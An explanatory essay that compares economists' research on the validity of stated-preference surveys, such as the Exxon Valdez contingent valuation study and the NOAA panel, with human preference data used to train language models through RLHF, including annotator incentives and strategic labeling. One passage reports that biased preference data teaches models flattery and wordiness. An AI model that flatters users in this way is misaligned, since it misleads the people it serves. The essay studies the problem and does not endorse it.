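# What research on the validity of stated preferences teaches about human feedback data for AI training

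## Two ways of asking people what they prefer

A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what people say in a survey rather than from what they do. Economists use stated preferences for things that nobody trades, such as a clean coastline or the survival of a species that most people will never see. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, date the idea to 1947 and its first known application to 1963, and put the number of studies by 2011 at 7,500 or more. Government agencies use the results to weigh policies, litigants to argue about damages, and companies to plan products.

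Companies that build AI systems collect similar answers. They show a person two responses from a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT), ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind of response people pick. In both cases, a lot depends on a short answer to an artificial question. Economists have spent decades testing whether such answers can be trusted, partly with funding from Exxon and the State of Alaska. AI developers started later, and some of what they need to know is already published in economics journals.

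### A vote on escort ships

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks what people would pay, or how they would vote at a given cost, for a described change. Its best-known application followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and Alaska sued. Fishermen had lost catch, but many people who would never visit the Sound also cared about the damage. Economists call their loss passive-use value, and it does not show up in market data. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reports the survey that the state commissioned to measure it.

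Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and completed 1,043 interviews. They described the damage with maps and photographs, and said that without action a comparable spill would almost certainly hit the Sound within ten years. They said a program of Coast Guard escort ships could prevent the damage. The oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay a single extra charge on its federal taxes. The interviewer then read out some legitimate reasons for voting no (the ships would protect only the Sound, the household might have better uses for the money), named a price, and asked "would you vote for the program or against it?"

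Four equivalent groups each heard a different price. At $10, 67 percent voted for the ships. The share was 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120.

A single vote shows only whether a household's willingness to pay, the most money it would give up to obtain the change, is above or below the price. A second question at a higher or lower price narrowed this to an interval. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to the intervals and estimated the median, the amount that half of households would pay, at $31. Multiplying this by an adjusted count of American households gave $2.8 billion. They avoided the mean, which was much more sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve. Under four different assumptions, the mean was $67, $94, $220 and infinity, while the median stayed between $27 and $46. Some votes did not reflect how much the respondent valued the change. Among the 377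 respondents who turned down both prices, a third said that the oil companies ought to pay.

A choice experiment takes the good apart. MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine ecosystems, explains the difference with a beach: contingent valuation treats the beach as a whole, and a choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes. Respondents choose repeatedly among options that differ in several attributes, usually including price. A single task might look like this made-up one:

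| | Plan A | Plan B | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline protected from oil | 400 miles | 900 miles | none |
| Years for seabirds to recover after a spill | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| One-time cost to your household | $20 | $60 | $0 |

The respondent picks a column and then sees another table with different numbers. The analyst uses many such picks to estimate how much each attribute counts. Suppose a protected mile adds 0.002 to an option's score and a dollar of cost subtracts 0.02. A mile then offsets ten cents of cost, so 500 extra miles are worth $50 to the household. A ministry can compare this value with the cost of the plan because both are in dollars.

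### The NOAA panel

The argument over contingent valuation continued after the Exxon Valdez damage claims were settled in 1991. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1989 that passive-use losses could count toward damages, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, to write rules for assessing them. After the next big spill, a company could owe billions of dollars on the basis of a survey. Consultants to Exxon assembled evidence that contingent valuation could not reliably measure passive-use losses. NOAA responded by appointing a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

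Nearly all the experts in the dispute had a connection to one side. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, names Daniel Kahneman and Daniel McFadden among the researchers who testified to the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson had led the Alaska study, whose listed advisers include Solow and the survey researcher Howard Schuman, both of whom later joined the panel.

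Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, agreed with critics that people overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. They also shared the critics' worries that stated amounts sometimes hardly rise with the size of the benefit, and that respondents may be enjoying the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause instead of valuing the specific program. But they were not persuaded that the answers contain no useful information. They concluded that a study following their guidelines could give a court figures reliable enough to serve as "the starting point" for assessing damages, though the court should not treat those figures as the award.

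The guidelines are cautious throughout. The interviewer should ask for a vote at a fixed price, because a respondent who faces a fixed price has no strategic reason to misreport. An open question about the most people would pay is unlike anything they do in daily life, and it lets them name a large sum just to make a point. Designers should ask about payment instead of compensation, since people exaggerate the compensation they would need. Where a design choice is unclear, they should take the option that lowers the estimate. They should also interview face to face if they can, test the questionnaire and photographs beforehand, and remind respondents of comparable undamaged places just before the vote. The questionnaire should allow "no answer" as an answer and ask people why they voted as they did.

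The panel also put the burden of proof on whoever designs the survey. It would judge a study's findings unreliable if the study suffered from any one of these faults:

- many people refused the survey or skipped the valuation question;
- answers responded too little to the scale of the environmental damage;
- respondents did not understand the task;
- respondents did not believe that the environment would recover fully, as the scenario promised;
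- respondents did not explain their yes and no votes, or explained them without reference to the program's cost or value.

Only some of this advice has lasted. Johnston and colleagues still regard the vote as fundamental. Researchers never widely adopted the recommendation to use personal interviews, and the panel could not have foreseen internet surveys. It also did not consider choice experiments, which are now common.

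Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. In its 1993 suggestions for research, the panel therefore proposed that the government carefully value a few standard oil spills. Later surveys would ask respondents only whether they would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new spill, compared with a standard one. AI developers now collect judgments on almost exactly this kind of five-step scale.

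### From a judgment to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce responses that a second model, fitted to human judgments, scores highly. Developers resort to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, whereas most people can tell the better of two. It goes like this:

1. Someone supplies a prompt. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, uses a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish.
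2. The developer generates two responses to the prompt. These preferably come from the model in training or a recent version of it, because each model has its own habits of writing and comparisons between some other model's responses help less.
3. An annotator, a person who labels or compares items to produce data, reads both and judges which is better. This judgment is a pairwise comparison. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a scale with an even number of steps rules out a tie. Developers commonly throw the grades away and keep only the winner. Some critics doubt that every such label records a preference at all.
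4. The collected judgments, with their prompts and responses, form a preference dataset. The developer uses it to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.
5. The model in training writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person needs to read these responses.

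The last step makes the third matter more. If annotators tend to favor long answers, longer answers get higher scores, and training then pushes the model to write them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert lists wordiness, flattery and formatting habits among the faults that pass from the data into the finished model. Methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons depend on the same judgments.

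Lambert's account of how developers buy these judgments makes an odd contrast with Alaska. In a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks serve for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months, seven focus groups and four pilot surveys preparing a questionnaire built around a single program. The purposes differ, of course: a preference dataset covers a great many prompts, and no opposing lawyer will cross-examine the designer. Still, Lambert himself says that the effect of small changes in the interface is not well studied, and for a survey researcher the interface is half the instrument. (The instrument is everything the respondent or annotator sees and hears: wording, order, response options, layout and instructions.)

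### The formula that both fields share

To turn judgments into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r$ for the score. The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If $y$ scores 1.39 more than $y'$, then $e^{-1.39}$ is about 0.25, so annotators prefer $y$ about 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the time. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. Each judgment adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In the 80 percent case, the penalty is 0.22 if the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 1.61 if they chose the other.

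The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change any of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. A high score therefore does not show that a response is good, because the response may just be the less bad of two wrong answers.

The formula also requires a consistency that people may not have. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, and B to C 80 percent of the time. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1, and the formula multiplies them, so annotators must prefer A to C at 16 to 1, or 94 percent of the time. If they lean toward C instead, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear often in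 the data. The developer still gets a score for every response, and cannot tell from the scores alone whether the assumption held. Lambert thinks it is unlikely to hold, because preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, sometimes run in circles, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number.

Economists analyze choice experiments with the same family of models. They assume that an option's value to a respondent is a score plus a random part. The usual assumption about the random part leads to a logistic rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is $e$ raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same term for all the options. In the made-up coastal task, with the weights given there and a further 0.1 subtracted for each year of recovery, Plan A scores 0.2, Plan B scores 0.1 and no plan scores −0.8. The rule predicts that 44 percent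 of respondents choose Plan A, 40 percent Plan B and 16 percent neither. With only two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. The models are similar because they have a common origin. Johnston and colleagues trace the framework of stated preference research to work that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, and Pukdee and colleagues cite the same work as a forerunner of theirs.

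A valuation economist and an AI developer both infer a hidden value from noisy choices, though their settings differ in important ways, starting with the absence of a price in AI feedback comparisons. Both also risk mistaking other influences for value, because their models count anything that consistently shifts choices as value. For example, if people tend to choose the response on the left, and better responses appear there more often, the fitted model cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

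### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human judgment for rewards. In mathematics and programming, they use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests and rewards the model if it is right. They can also build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Elsewhere, they often have another model make the comparisons, a method called AI feedback. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when someone has to judge which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder.

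Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and rely on AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. This is one well-placed practitioner's account, and the secrecy he complains of makes it hard to check. He also reports that Arena, a company that lets the public compare models side by side, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within some eight months of offering such tests to businesses. That shows demand for human comparisons in evaluating models, but is little evidence of demand for them in training.

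Using a ready-made reward model does not avoid the problem either, because somebody had to collect the comparisons behind it. Developers who still ask people tend to ask about matters that no program can check. Economists likewise fall back on contingent valuation where there is no market to observe, so the answers matter most where there is the least outside evidence.

### Reliability and validity

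Valuation researchers have settled terms for judging such answers. Boyle and Bishop base their framework for assessing a study's accuracy on reliability and validity.

A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning is reliable, even if the person on it weighs 75. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* sets a looser standard for surveys, under which people may change the amounts they state from one occasion to the next as long as their rank order stays the same. This looser standard doesn't work for an annotator choosing between two responses, who either picks the same response again or does not.

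Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers distinguish three kinds. In *Lessons Learned*, Mullarkey (1999) extended this classification from contingent valuation to conjoint analysis, the marketing technique from which choice experiments developed.

A question has content validity if it describes the right thing in words that respondents understand, without steering them toward an answer. Most of the NOAA guidelines concern content validity. In preference data, it depends on the labeling instructions, the screen shown to annotators, and whether annotators know enough to judge the responses.

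Answers have construct validity if they vary as theory predicts. People should buy less of something as its price rises, and in the Alaska survey the share of yes votes fell from 67 percent at $10 to 34 percent at $120. This is a real but easy test, since even a careless respondent notices the price. Similarly, annotators should judge a response less favorably after someone inserts a factual error into it.

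Criterion validity is the degree to which answers match an outside standard, such as what people pay when they have to hand over real money. It provides the most convincing evidence and is the hardest to establish. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that no outside standard exists for passive-use values, and concluded that researchers should require at least some internal consistency. They saw a partial solution in creating an artificial opportunity to pay for a good of the same type, then comparing what one group says it would give with what another group gives. AI developers can run a similar test by using prompts with checkable answers and seeing whether annotators picked the correct response. An annotator who does well on those prompts may still be a poor judge of responses that can't be checked this way, such as poems.

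## Theory: what an answer reveals when little depends on it

Even without an outside standard to check an answer against, an economist can ask what reason the person had to give it. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) explain and extend a theory of survey answers they published in 2007.

In economic theory, a survey question is consequential if respondents believe their answers have at least a small chance of influencing a decision and care how that decision turns out. If either condition fails, the question is inconsequential, and any answer serves respondents equally well. The theory then gives no prediction about which answer they will choose. It doesn't imply that they will lie, since people may tell the truth out of habit or courtesy.

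Carson and Groves think most valuation surveys are consequential, because people care about the program, or at least about the tax, and few would believe that an agency would pay for a survey it planned to ignore. Economists can then analyze an answer as behavior, like a vote or a purchase. But when people answer to influence a decision, whether they have a reason to answer truthfully depends on the form of the question.

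### Why a single vote rewards truth

If the escort ships cost each household $30, a household willing to pay up to $40 for them would be $10 better off with the program. A yes vote can only make the program more likely, so yes is this household's best answer however other households vote. A household that values the ships at $20 would lose $10 if the program went ahead, so it should vote no. Neither household can gain by misstating its preference. Economists call a question incentive compatible when truthful answers serve the respondent's own interest.

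The argument holds only if the government can enforce the payment, the offer is a single take-it-or-leave-it alternative to the present situation, and the answer does not affect any other decision. Suppose a charity asks instead whether people would donate $30 toward the ships. A yes makes the appeal more likely to go ahead, and the respondent can decide later whether to pay. Carson and Groves expect such a survey to overstate what the ships are worth to people, and the actual donations to understate it, because some supporters will leave the giving to others. The gap between the two is therefore a poor measure of the survey's error.

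They apply the same reasoning to consumer goods. A shopper who might want a new product has an incentive to say they would buy it, so that the company launches it, while a shopper who already buys a product has an incentive to exaggerate how much its price matters. Surveys do tend to overpredict sales of new products and to make existing customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

An open question about the most someone would pay gives people several reasons to misstate the amount. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, explain that a supporter should overstate if she thinks the agency will add up the amounts to decide whether to go ahead, and understate if she thinks her answer will set her own bill. Carson and Groves add that someone who values the ships at $20 but expects them to cost each household $30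 should answer zero. Some of the zeros in such a survey may therefore come from people who value the good.

With three options, a respondent may have a reason not to choose her favorite, as voters sometimes do in elections. In the made-up coastal task, suppose she likes Plan B best and Plan A second, but thinks Plan B has little support. If the most popular option wins, she should choose Plan A to avoid ending up with no plan. She should choose her favorite if she has no idea what others will choose, but people usually have some idea.

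Repeating the task adds another difficulty. A respondent who has seen a plan offered at $20 may refuse the same plan at $60, even if it is worth $60 to her, because she now thinks the agency can supply it for less. The second price in the Alaska interviews may have had the same effect. An agency could give people a reason to treat each task separately by promising to draw one at random and ignore the rest. But respondents may not believe the agency would throw away data it had paid for.

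None of these tactics produces random errors. In the data, a respondent who settles for her second choice looks just like someone who prefers it.

Each judgment in a pairwise comparison affects the scores of many other responses, because the developer uses it to train a reward model rather than to choose between the two responses shown. Although each comparison has only two options, an annotator's working day therefore has more in common with a long choice experiment than with the vote on escort ships.

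### Objections to the theory

People make mistakes even when they would earn the most by answering truthfully. In some experiments, the researcher tells each participant what an outcome is worth to them in cash, so the researcher knows the truthful answer. In one that Carson and Groves cite, about half the participants answered truthfully, 41 percent understated and 12 percent overstated. People generally seem to make more mistakes when the rules are complicated. Carson and Groves left such errors out of their 2007 theory, and they now say the errors are probably more common than economists had thought.

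A psychologist would object that wording and format shift answers in ways that respondents' interests don't explain. Carson and Groves reply that different formats carry different incentives and information, so the answers ought to differ, and that the same psychology affects what people do in shops. But this does not fully explain an experiment they mention, in which half the respondents saw a list of amounts that started low and the other half saw one that started high. The order affected the answers, though it is hard to see how it changed anyone's interests. Carson and Groves suggest that one of the lists may have broken a convention of conversation, which is itself a psychological explanation.

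The whole theory depends on respondents believing that their answers matter. Zawojska and Krawczyk point out that survey scripts may fail to convince people of this, that nobody can measure the belief objectively, and that it may depend on how much a person wants the program. They also cite recent work suggesting that the belief can itself distort answers. A respondent who thinks her vote could impose a tax on everyone may vote from a sense of responsibility for others instead of her own preference.

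Carson and Groves also make the theory hard to refute. They dismiss most laboratory tests of hypothetical bias because participants who know that nothing depends on their answers face an inconsequential question. They argue that the theory predicts the result of one well-known experiment if participants thought the question was consequential, and makes no prediction if they didn't. They may be right, but then the experiment gives the theory little support. Experiments that vary the chance that a vote will be binding are a fairer test.

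### Annotators, users and leaderboard voters

An annotator on a flat rate earns the same whether she picks response A or response B. She may never use the trained model, and if she does, her judgments will have had very little effect on its behavior. Her answer's effect on the model is therefore close to inconsequential for her. But careful reading takes effort, and when every answer pays the same, she earns more per hour by answering quickly.

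Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this by assuming that an annotator either considers an item carefully or picks at random. Suppose careful annotators would choose A 80 percent of the time, and this annotator is careful on 60 percent of items. She then chooses A with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, and more data would make the estimate steadier. But this optimistically assumes that careless errors are random. An annotator who saves time by always picking the longer response adds a bias that more data will not remove.

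If the vendor checks her work, her answers affect whether she keeps the job, so she has a reason to pick the response that the checker would pick.

A user who clicks a thumbs-up earns nothing and loses a second or two. Unlike most annotators, this user wanted the response for some purpose and will probably use the model again after further training. Both parts of consequentiality are present, but barely, because one click hardly changes the model and everyone shares whatever improvement it brings. As with donations toward the escort ships, users can easily leave the job to others. On this reasoning, those who do click will tend to be unusually pleased or annoyed. They have little reason to lie, although someone who wants shorter answers in future might mark down a good long one.

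Volunteers who vote on a public leaderboard, such as Arena's, are also unpaid. They get two free answers to a prompt of their own, and some of them use the models they are ranking. A curious visitor with no favorite loses nothing by voting honestly. But an employee or fan of one company who recognizes its model's style has an incentive to vote for it even when its answer is worse. The site asks which response is better but uses the vote to rank companies' products, which breaks the condition that an answer must not affect any other decision. Caring about the outcome usually makes respondents to a valuation survey more reliable, but the leaderboard voters who care most may be the least reliable.

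### Paying annotators to agree

A buyer who wants more effort from annotators could pay a bonus for good work, but a preference has no correct answer to check it against. The obvious substitute is to pay annotators when their answers match. Suppose an annotator prefers A, believes that 70 percent of her colleagues prefer B, and earns 10 cents if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She expects to earn 7 cents by reporting B and 3 cents by reporting A. The bonus therefore rewards her for predicting her colleagues' answers, and in this case for misreporting her own preference.

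If everyone who prefers A reasons this way, the developer sees a unanimous verdict instead of a 70–30 split. A 70–30 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, but no finite gap fits a unanimous verdict. Annotators could earn even more by all choosing the response on the left. Each would then earn 10 cents every time, and the developer would learn nothing about their preferences.

An agreement bonus works well enough when an annotator expects most colleagues to share her view, as when one response contains an obvious error. It does the most damage on questions of taste, where developers most need human judgment.

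### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have looked for payments that reward people for answering honestly even when they hold a minority view. Zawojska and Krawczyk trace this work to Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) and Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction method (2005).

In peer prediction, the buyer uses an annotator's report to forecast a colleague's report, and pays her according to the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the buyer knows that an annotator who prefers A has a 30 percent chance of drawing a colleague who prefers A, and that an annotator who prefers B has a 20 percent chance. If she reports A, the buyer forecasts a 30 percent chance that her colleague will report A. If she reports B, the forecast is 20 percent. The buyer pays her 10 cents minus a penalty of 10 cents times the square of the forecast's error.

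The annotator who prefers A believes the forecast that her colleague has a 30 percent chance of choosing A. If she reports A, she receives 5.1 cents when the colleague chooses A and 9.1 cents when the colleague chooses B, or 7.9 cents on average. If she reports B, she receives 3.6 or 9.6 cents, or 7.8 cents on average. She now earns more by answering honestly, even though she is in the minority, but the difference is only a tenth of a cent. The buyer could increase the payments. A larger difficulty is that the buyer must know the percentages beforehand and the annotators must believe the same ones, which is a demanding requirement for a new pair of poems. The annotator must also expect her colleague to be honest, and people with different preferences must hold different expectations about others.

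The Bayesian truth serum works even if the buyer doesn't know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, and the rest rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 30 percent choose A and the average prediction was 23 percent, the people who chose A earn a positive score. The people who chose B earn a negative score, because B's share was 70 percent and the average prediction was 77 percent.

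This favors honesty because people tend to take their own preference as a sign of what others prefer. Someone who likes A expects A to be more popular than other people think it is, so answering A seems more likely to be rewarded. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs about the population, that people with the same preference draw the same conclusion from it, that the group is large, and that the others answer honestly. Few annotators could check this reasoning. Zawojska and Krawczyk note that researchers who use such methods often just tell participants that answering truthfully may benefit them.

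In their own experiment, they tried choice-matching, a newer method meant to be easier to explain. They asked residents of Warsaw how they would split 1,000 złoty between themselves and a charity that plants forests, and then how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. They also told half the sample that a few randomly drawn people would really donate the average amount chosen by others who had named a similar tax for the panels. Anyone who exaggerated their support for the panels could therefore be grouped with generous people and give away more than they wanted.

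Among the 195 people in the analysis, the average stated value of the panels was 300 złoty with choice-matching and 198 without it, and the medians were 120 and 100. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody knows what the panels were worth to these people, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The incentive was also weak. It depends on people who value the panels similarly also making similar donations, and the rank correlation between the two amounts was only 0.145. In a follow-up survey, about half the respondents expected the two amounts to rise together. Choice-matching was also harder to follow, with 58 percent of that group saying they definitely understood the instructions, against 81 percent of the others.

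### Strategic and careless annotators in RLHF

AI researchers have begun to study these questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses payment schemes from this tradition alongside recent work on RLHF, and notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Most of the research deals with one of these problems at a time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who want to pull the finished model toward their own tastes. To make one of their examples concrete, suppose there are two labelers, Ann, who cares only about warmth, and Bob, who cares only about detail. The first of two responses has 0.5 units of each, and the second has 0.75 units of warmth and no detail. If both labelers are honest, the first response wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if Ann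 pretends that she dislikes detail as strongly as she likes warmth, her reported value for the first response falls to zero, its total falls to 0.5, and the second response wins. Ann's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the pair's combined benefit falls from 1 to 0.75.

They prove that, in the worst case, one such labeler can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with $k$ labelers, any method that never rewards misreporting can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The theorem allows Carson and Groves's yes/no vote because that vote has only two options.

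As a remedy, they propose estimating each labeler's tastes separately and taking the median weight on each feature, so that one person's exaggeration changes the result very little. With enough labelers and data, the incentive to misreport becomes small and the model approaches the best one. The developer must know which features matter and assume that they add up in a simple way. The main results are mathematical and were not tested on people. One hired annotator among hundreds would misreport strategically only if they cared about the final model and knew roughly how the developer combines the labels. Such tactics seem more likely in a small panel that a company consults on a political topic.

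Liu, Wang and colleagues focus instead on effort. They propose checking annotators for self-consistency and tying pay to the result. They compare a fixed bonus for passing the check with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under either scheme, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly, but this loss shrinks much faster under proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the loss to about 25 percent of its earlier size under proportional pay and about 44 percent under the fixed bonus. They illustrate their argument with real annotation data, but their results about pay are theorems.

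In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues study golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers that the buyer mixes in with the ordinary ones. They argue that a golden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work, and that annotators should earn a bonus if their answers to such questions pass a statistical test. They ran experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and report that golden questions revealed annotators' behavior better than the usual attention checks from surveys, which instruct the reader to give a particular answer.

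Such a bonus avoids the main fault of paying for agreement, since an annotator can hold a minority view on every disputed pair and still collect it. But it rewards attention, and if she can tell the disputed pairs from the easy ones, it gives her no reason to answer the disputed ones honestly. Liu, Cai and colleagues select their golden questions with the help of a reward model, so a buyer who copies the method should check that the answers are also obvious to people.

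## Comparisons of stated answers with behaviour and outcomes

Valuation researchers compare what some people say they would pay with what other people pay when the payment is real, because they cannot use golden questions. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the payment or choice is real.

### Making the payment real

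In the standard design, called a split-sample experiment, the researcher randomly assigns participants to two groups and offers both the same good in the same words. One group imagines paying, while the other pays real money. Alternatively, the same people can answer both ways, but they may then try to make their answers agree.

The paying group also needs a reason to be honest, since buyers who expect to haggle start low. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that solves this problem. Each participant names the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her amount, she must buy at that price, and otherwise she cannot buy. Suppose a juicer is worth $30 to her. Her safest answer is $30, because if she says $45 she might have to buy at $40 and pay $10 more than it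 is worth to her, and if she says $20 she might miss the chance to buy at $25.

These comparisons require a good that the researcher can deliver, so most experiments have used ordinary products or charitable donations. Economists developed contingent valuation for things like the escort ships, but nobody could have charged half of a random sample of American households for a Coast Guard program and provided it only to them.

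### How large is the gap?

In early experiments during the 1970s and 1980s, people repeatedly said they would pay more for hunting permits than they actually paid, but a 1987 study of strawberries found no difference between survey answers and purchases.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found 59 studies that reported both stated and actual values. They kept the 28 in which both values were amounts people would pay, obtained by the same method. If a study compares answers to an open question with bids in an auction, a researcher can't tell whether a gap between the stated and actual values comes from the lack of real payment or from the change of method.

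The 28 studies supplied 83 comparisons, in which the ratio of stated to actual value ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. The median ratio was 1.35, an overstatement of 35 percent. A few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60, an overstatement of 160 percent. The median better describes a typical experiment, but an agency relying on a single survey cannot know whether that survey is typical.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratio grew with the amount people stated. Their simplest model predicts almost no bias at $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because if a group happens to give unusually high hypothetical answers, both its stated amount and its ratio go up, whatever the cause.

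Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, used far more evidence, drawing 131 studies from over 500 published and unpublished articles. A university press report on their work, Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, says that stated amounts were on average almost twice the actual ones. For consumer goods alone, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of only 21 percent across 115 comparisons in 77 studies. In 16 of those comparisons, people paid more than others had said they would.

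Some of the disagreement comes from how the averages were calculated. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results. If one study finds a ratio of 4 and another a ratio of 1, the ordinary mean is 2.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 2. They also removed two outliers, including a study in which the stated value was $109 and the actual value $12.

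The goods also differ in familiarity, since shoppers have bought groceries before and have some idea what they are worth. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 18 percent more overstatement for specialty goods, which people search for at length, than for everyday ones. An earlier meta-analysis found less overstatement for private goods than for public ones. Murphy and colleagues found the same when they rechecked its data, but in their own data the difference was significant in only some models.

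The meta-analyses appear to contradict each other about which question format produces less bias, but two of them classify the formats differently. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, and Penn and Hu associate choice experiments with a smaller gap between stated and actual values. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that methods which infer a price from choices overstate willingness to pay by about 11 percent more than direct questions. However, Murphy and colleagues group yes/no questions at a fixed price with choice experiments, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count closed questions about price as direct. Yes/no questions could therefore do well in both analyses even if choice experiments do worse.

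On student participants, I would not trust any of the three.

Murphy and colleagues linked students to more hypothetical bias, Schmidt and Bijmolt linked them to less, and Crane reports that Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than other people. Every study of students in Murphy and colleagues' data was also a laboratory study, so the setting could explain their result equally well. They also had no theory of hypothetical bias to guide their choice of variables, and their estimates changed with that choice. An agency therefore cannot correct its own survey result just by dividing it by a factor taken from this literature.

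### Totals and trade-offs

Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed nearly 60 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Many found that people making hypothetical choices overstated the total they would pay, or chose to buy nothing too rarely, but made trade-offs between attributes similar to those in the more realistic choices.

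The made-up coastal task shows how this can happen. The predicted shares were 44 percent for Plan A, 40 percent for Plan B and 16 percent for no plan. Suppose people who don't have to pay like the idea of doing something, and this adds 0.5 to each plan's score. The shares become 47, 43 and 10 percent. Support for having a plan is now too high, but the odds between Plan A and Plan B are unchanged.

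An annotator comparing two model responses can't reject both, so a general tendency to approve doesn't affect which one they prefer. The artificial setting can still bias the choice if it makes one attribute look more attractive than it would be in use. For instance, an annotator who will never have to act on a response may give too much credit for an impressive tone.

The results also vary by field. Haghani and colleagues report that health studies often find negligible bias, whereas studies of consumer goods and transport commonly find a lot. The direction of the bias can also reverse. Most research on travel finds that people value saving time less in surveys than their actual journeys imply.

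Moral feeling may explain some of the variation. In one pair of experiments that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias when choosing a voucher for themselves. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous and can do so in a survey without paying. They added that even real donations may be partly a payment for this feeling, which would make them a biased benchmark too.

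Newer evidence from health care suggests that the optimism about that field is a little too strong. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared predicted choices with real ones. The experiments correctly predicted 89 percent of the choices to accept a health product or service, but only 52 percent of the choices to decline, with a wide plausible range of 32 to 72 percent. If 100 people accept and 100 decline, a model with these accuracy rates predicts 137 acceptances, 48 of them wrongly.

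Studies also differ in how realistic their "real" choices are. In the second part of their review, published under the same title, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues sort the evidence into five levels of realism, from ordinary surveys to choices people make without knowing they are being watched. Only seven studies used choices of the last kind as their benchmark. Thirty-nine used experiments, often in a laboratory, in which the choice had some consequence. According to Crane, Hu himself is skeptical of such "real" spending and thinks the true gap could be larger.

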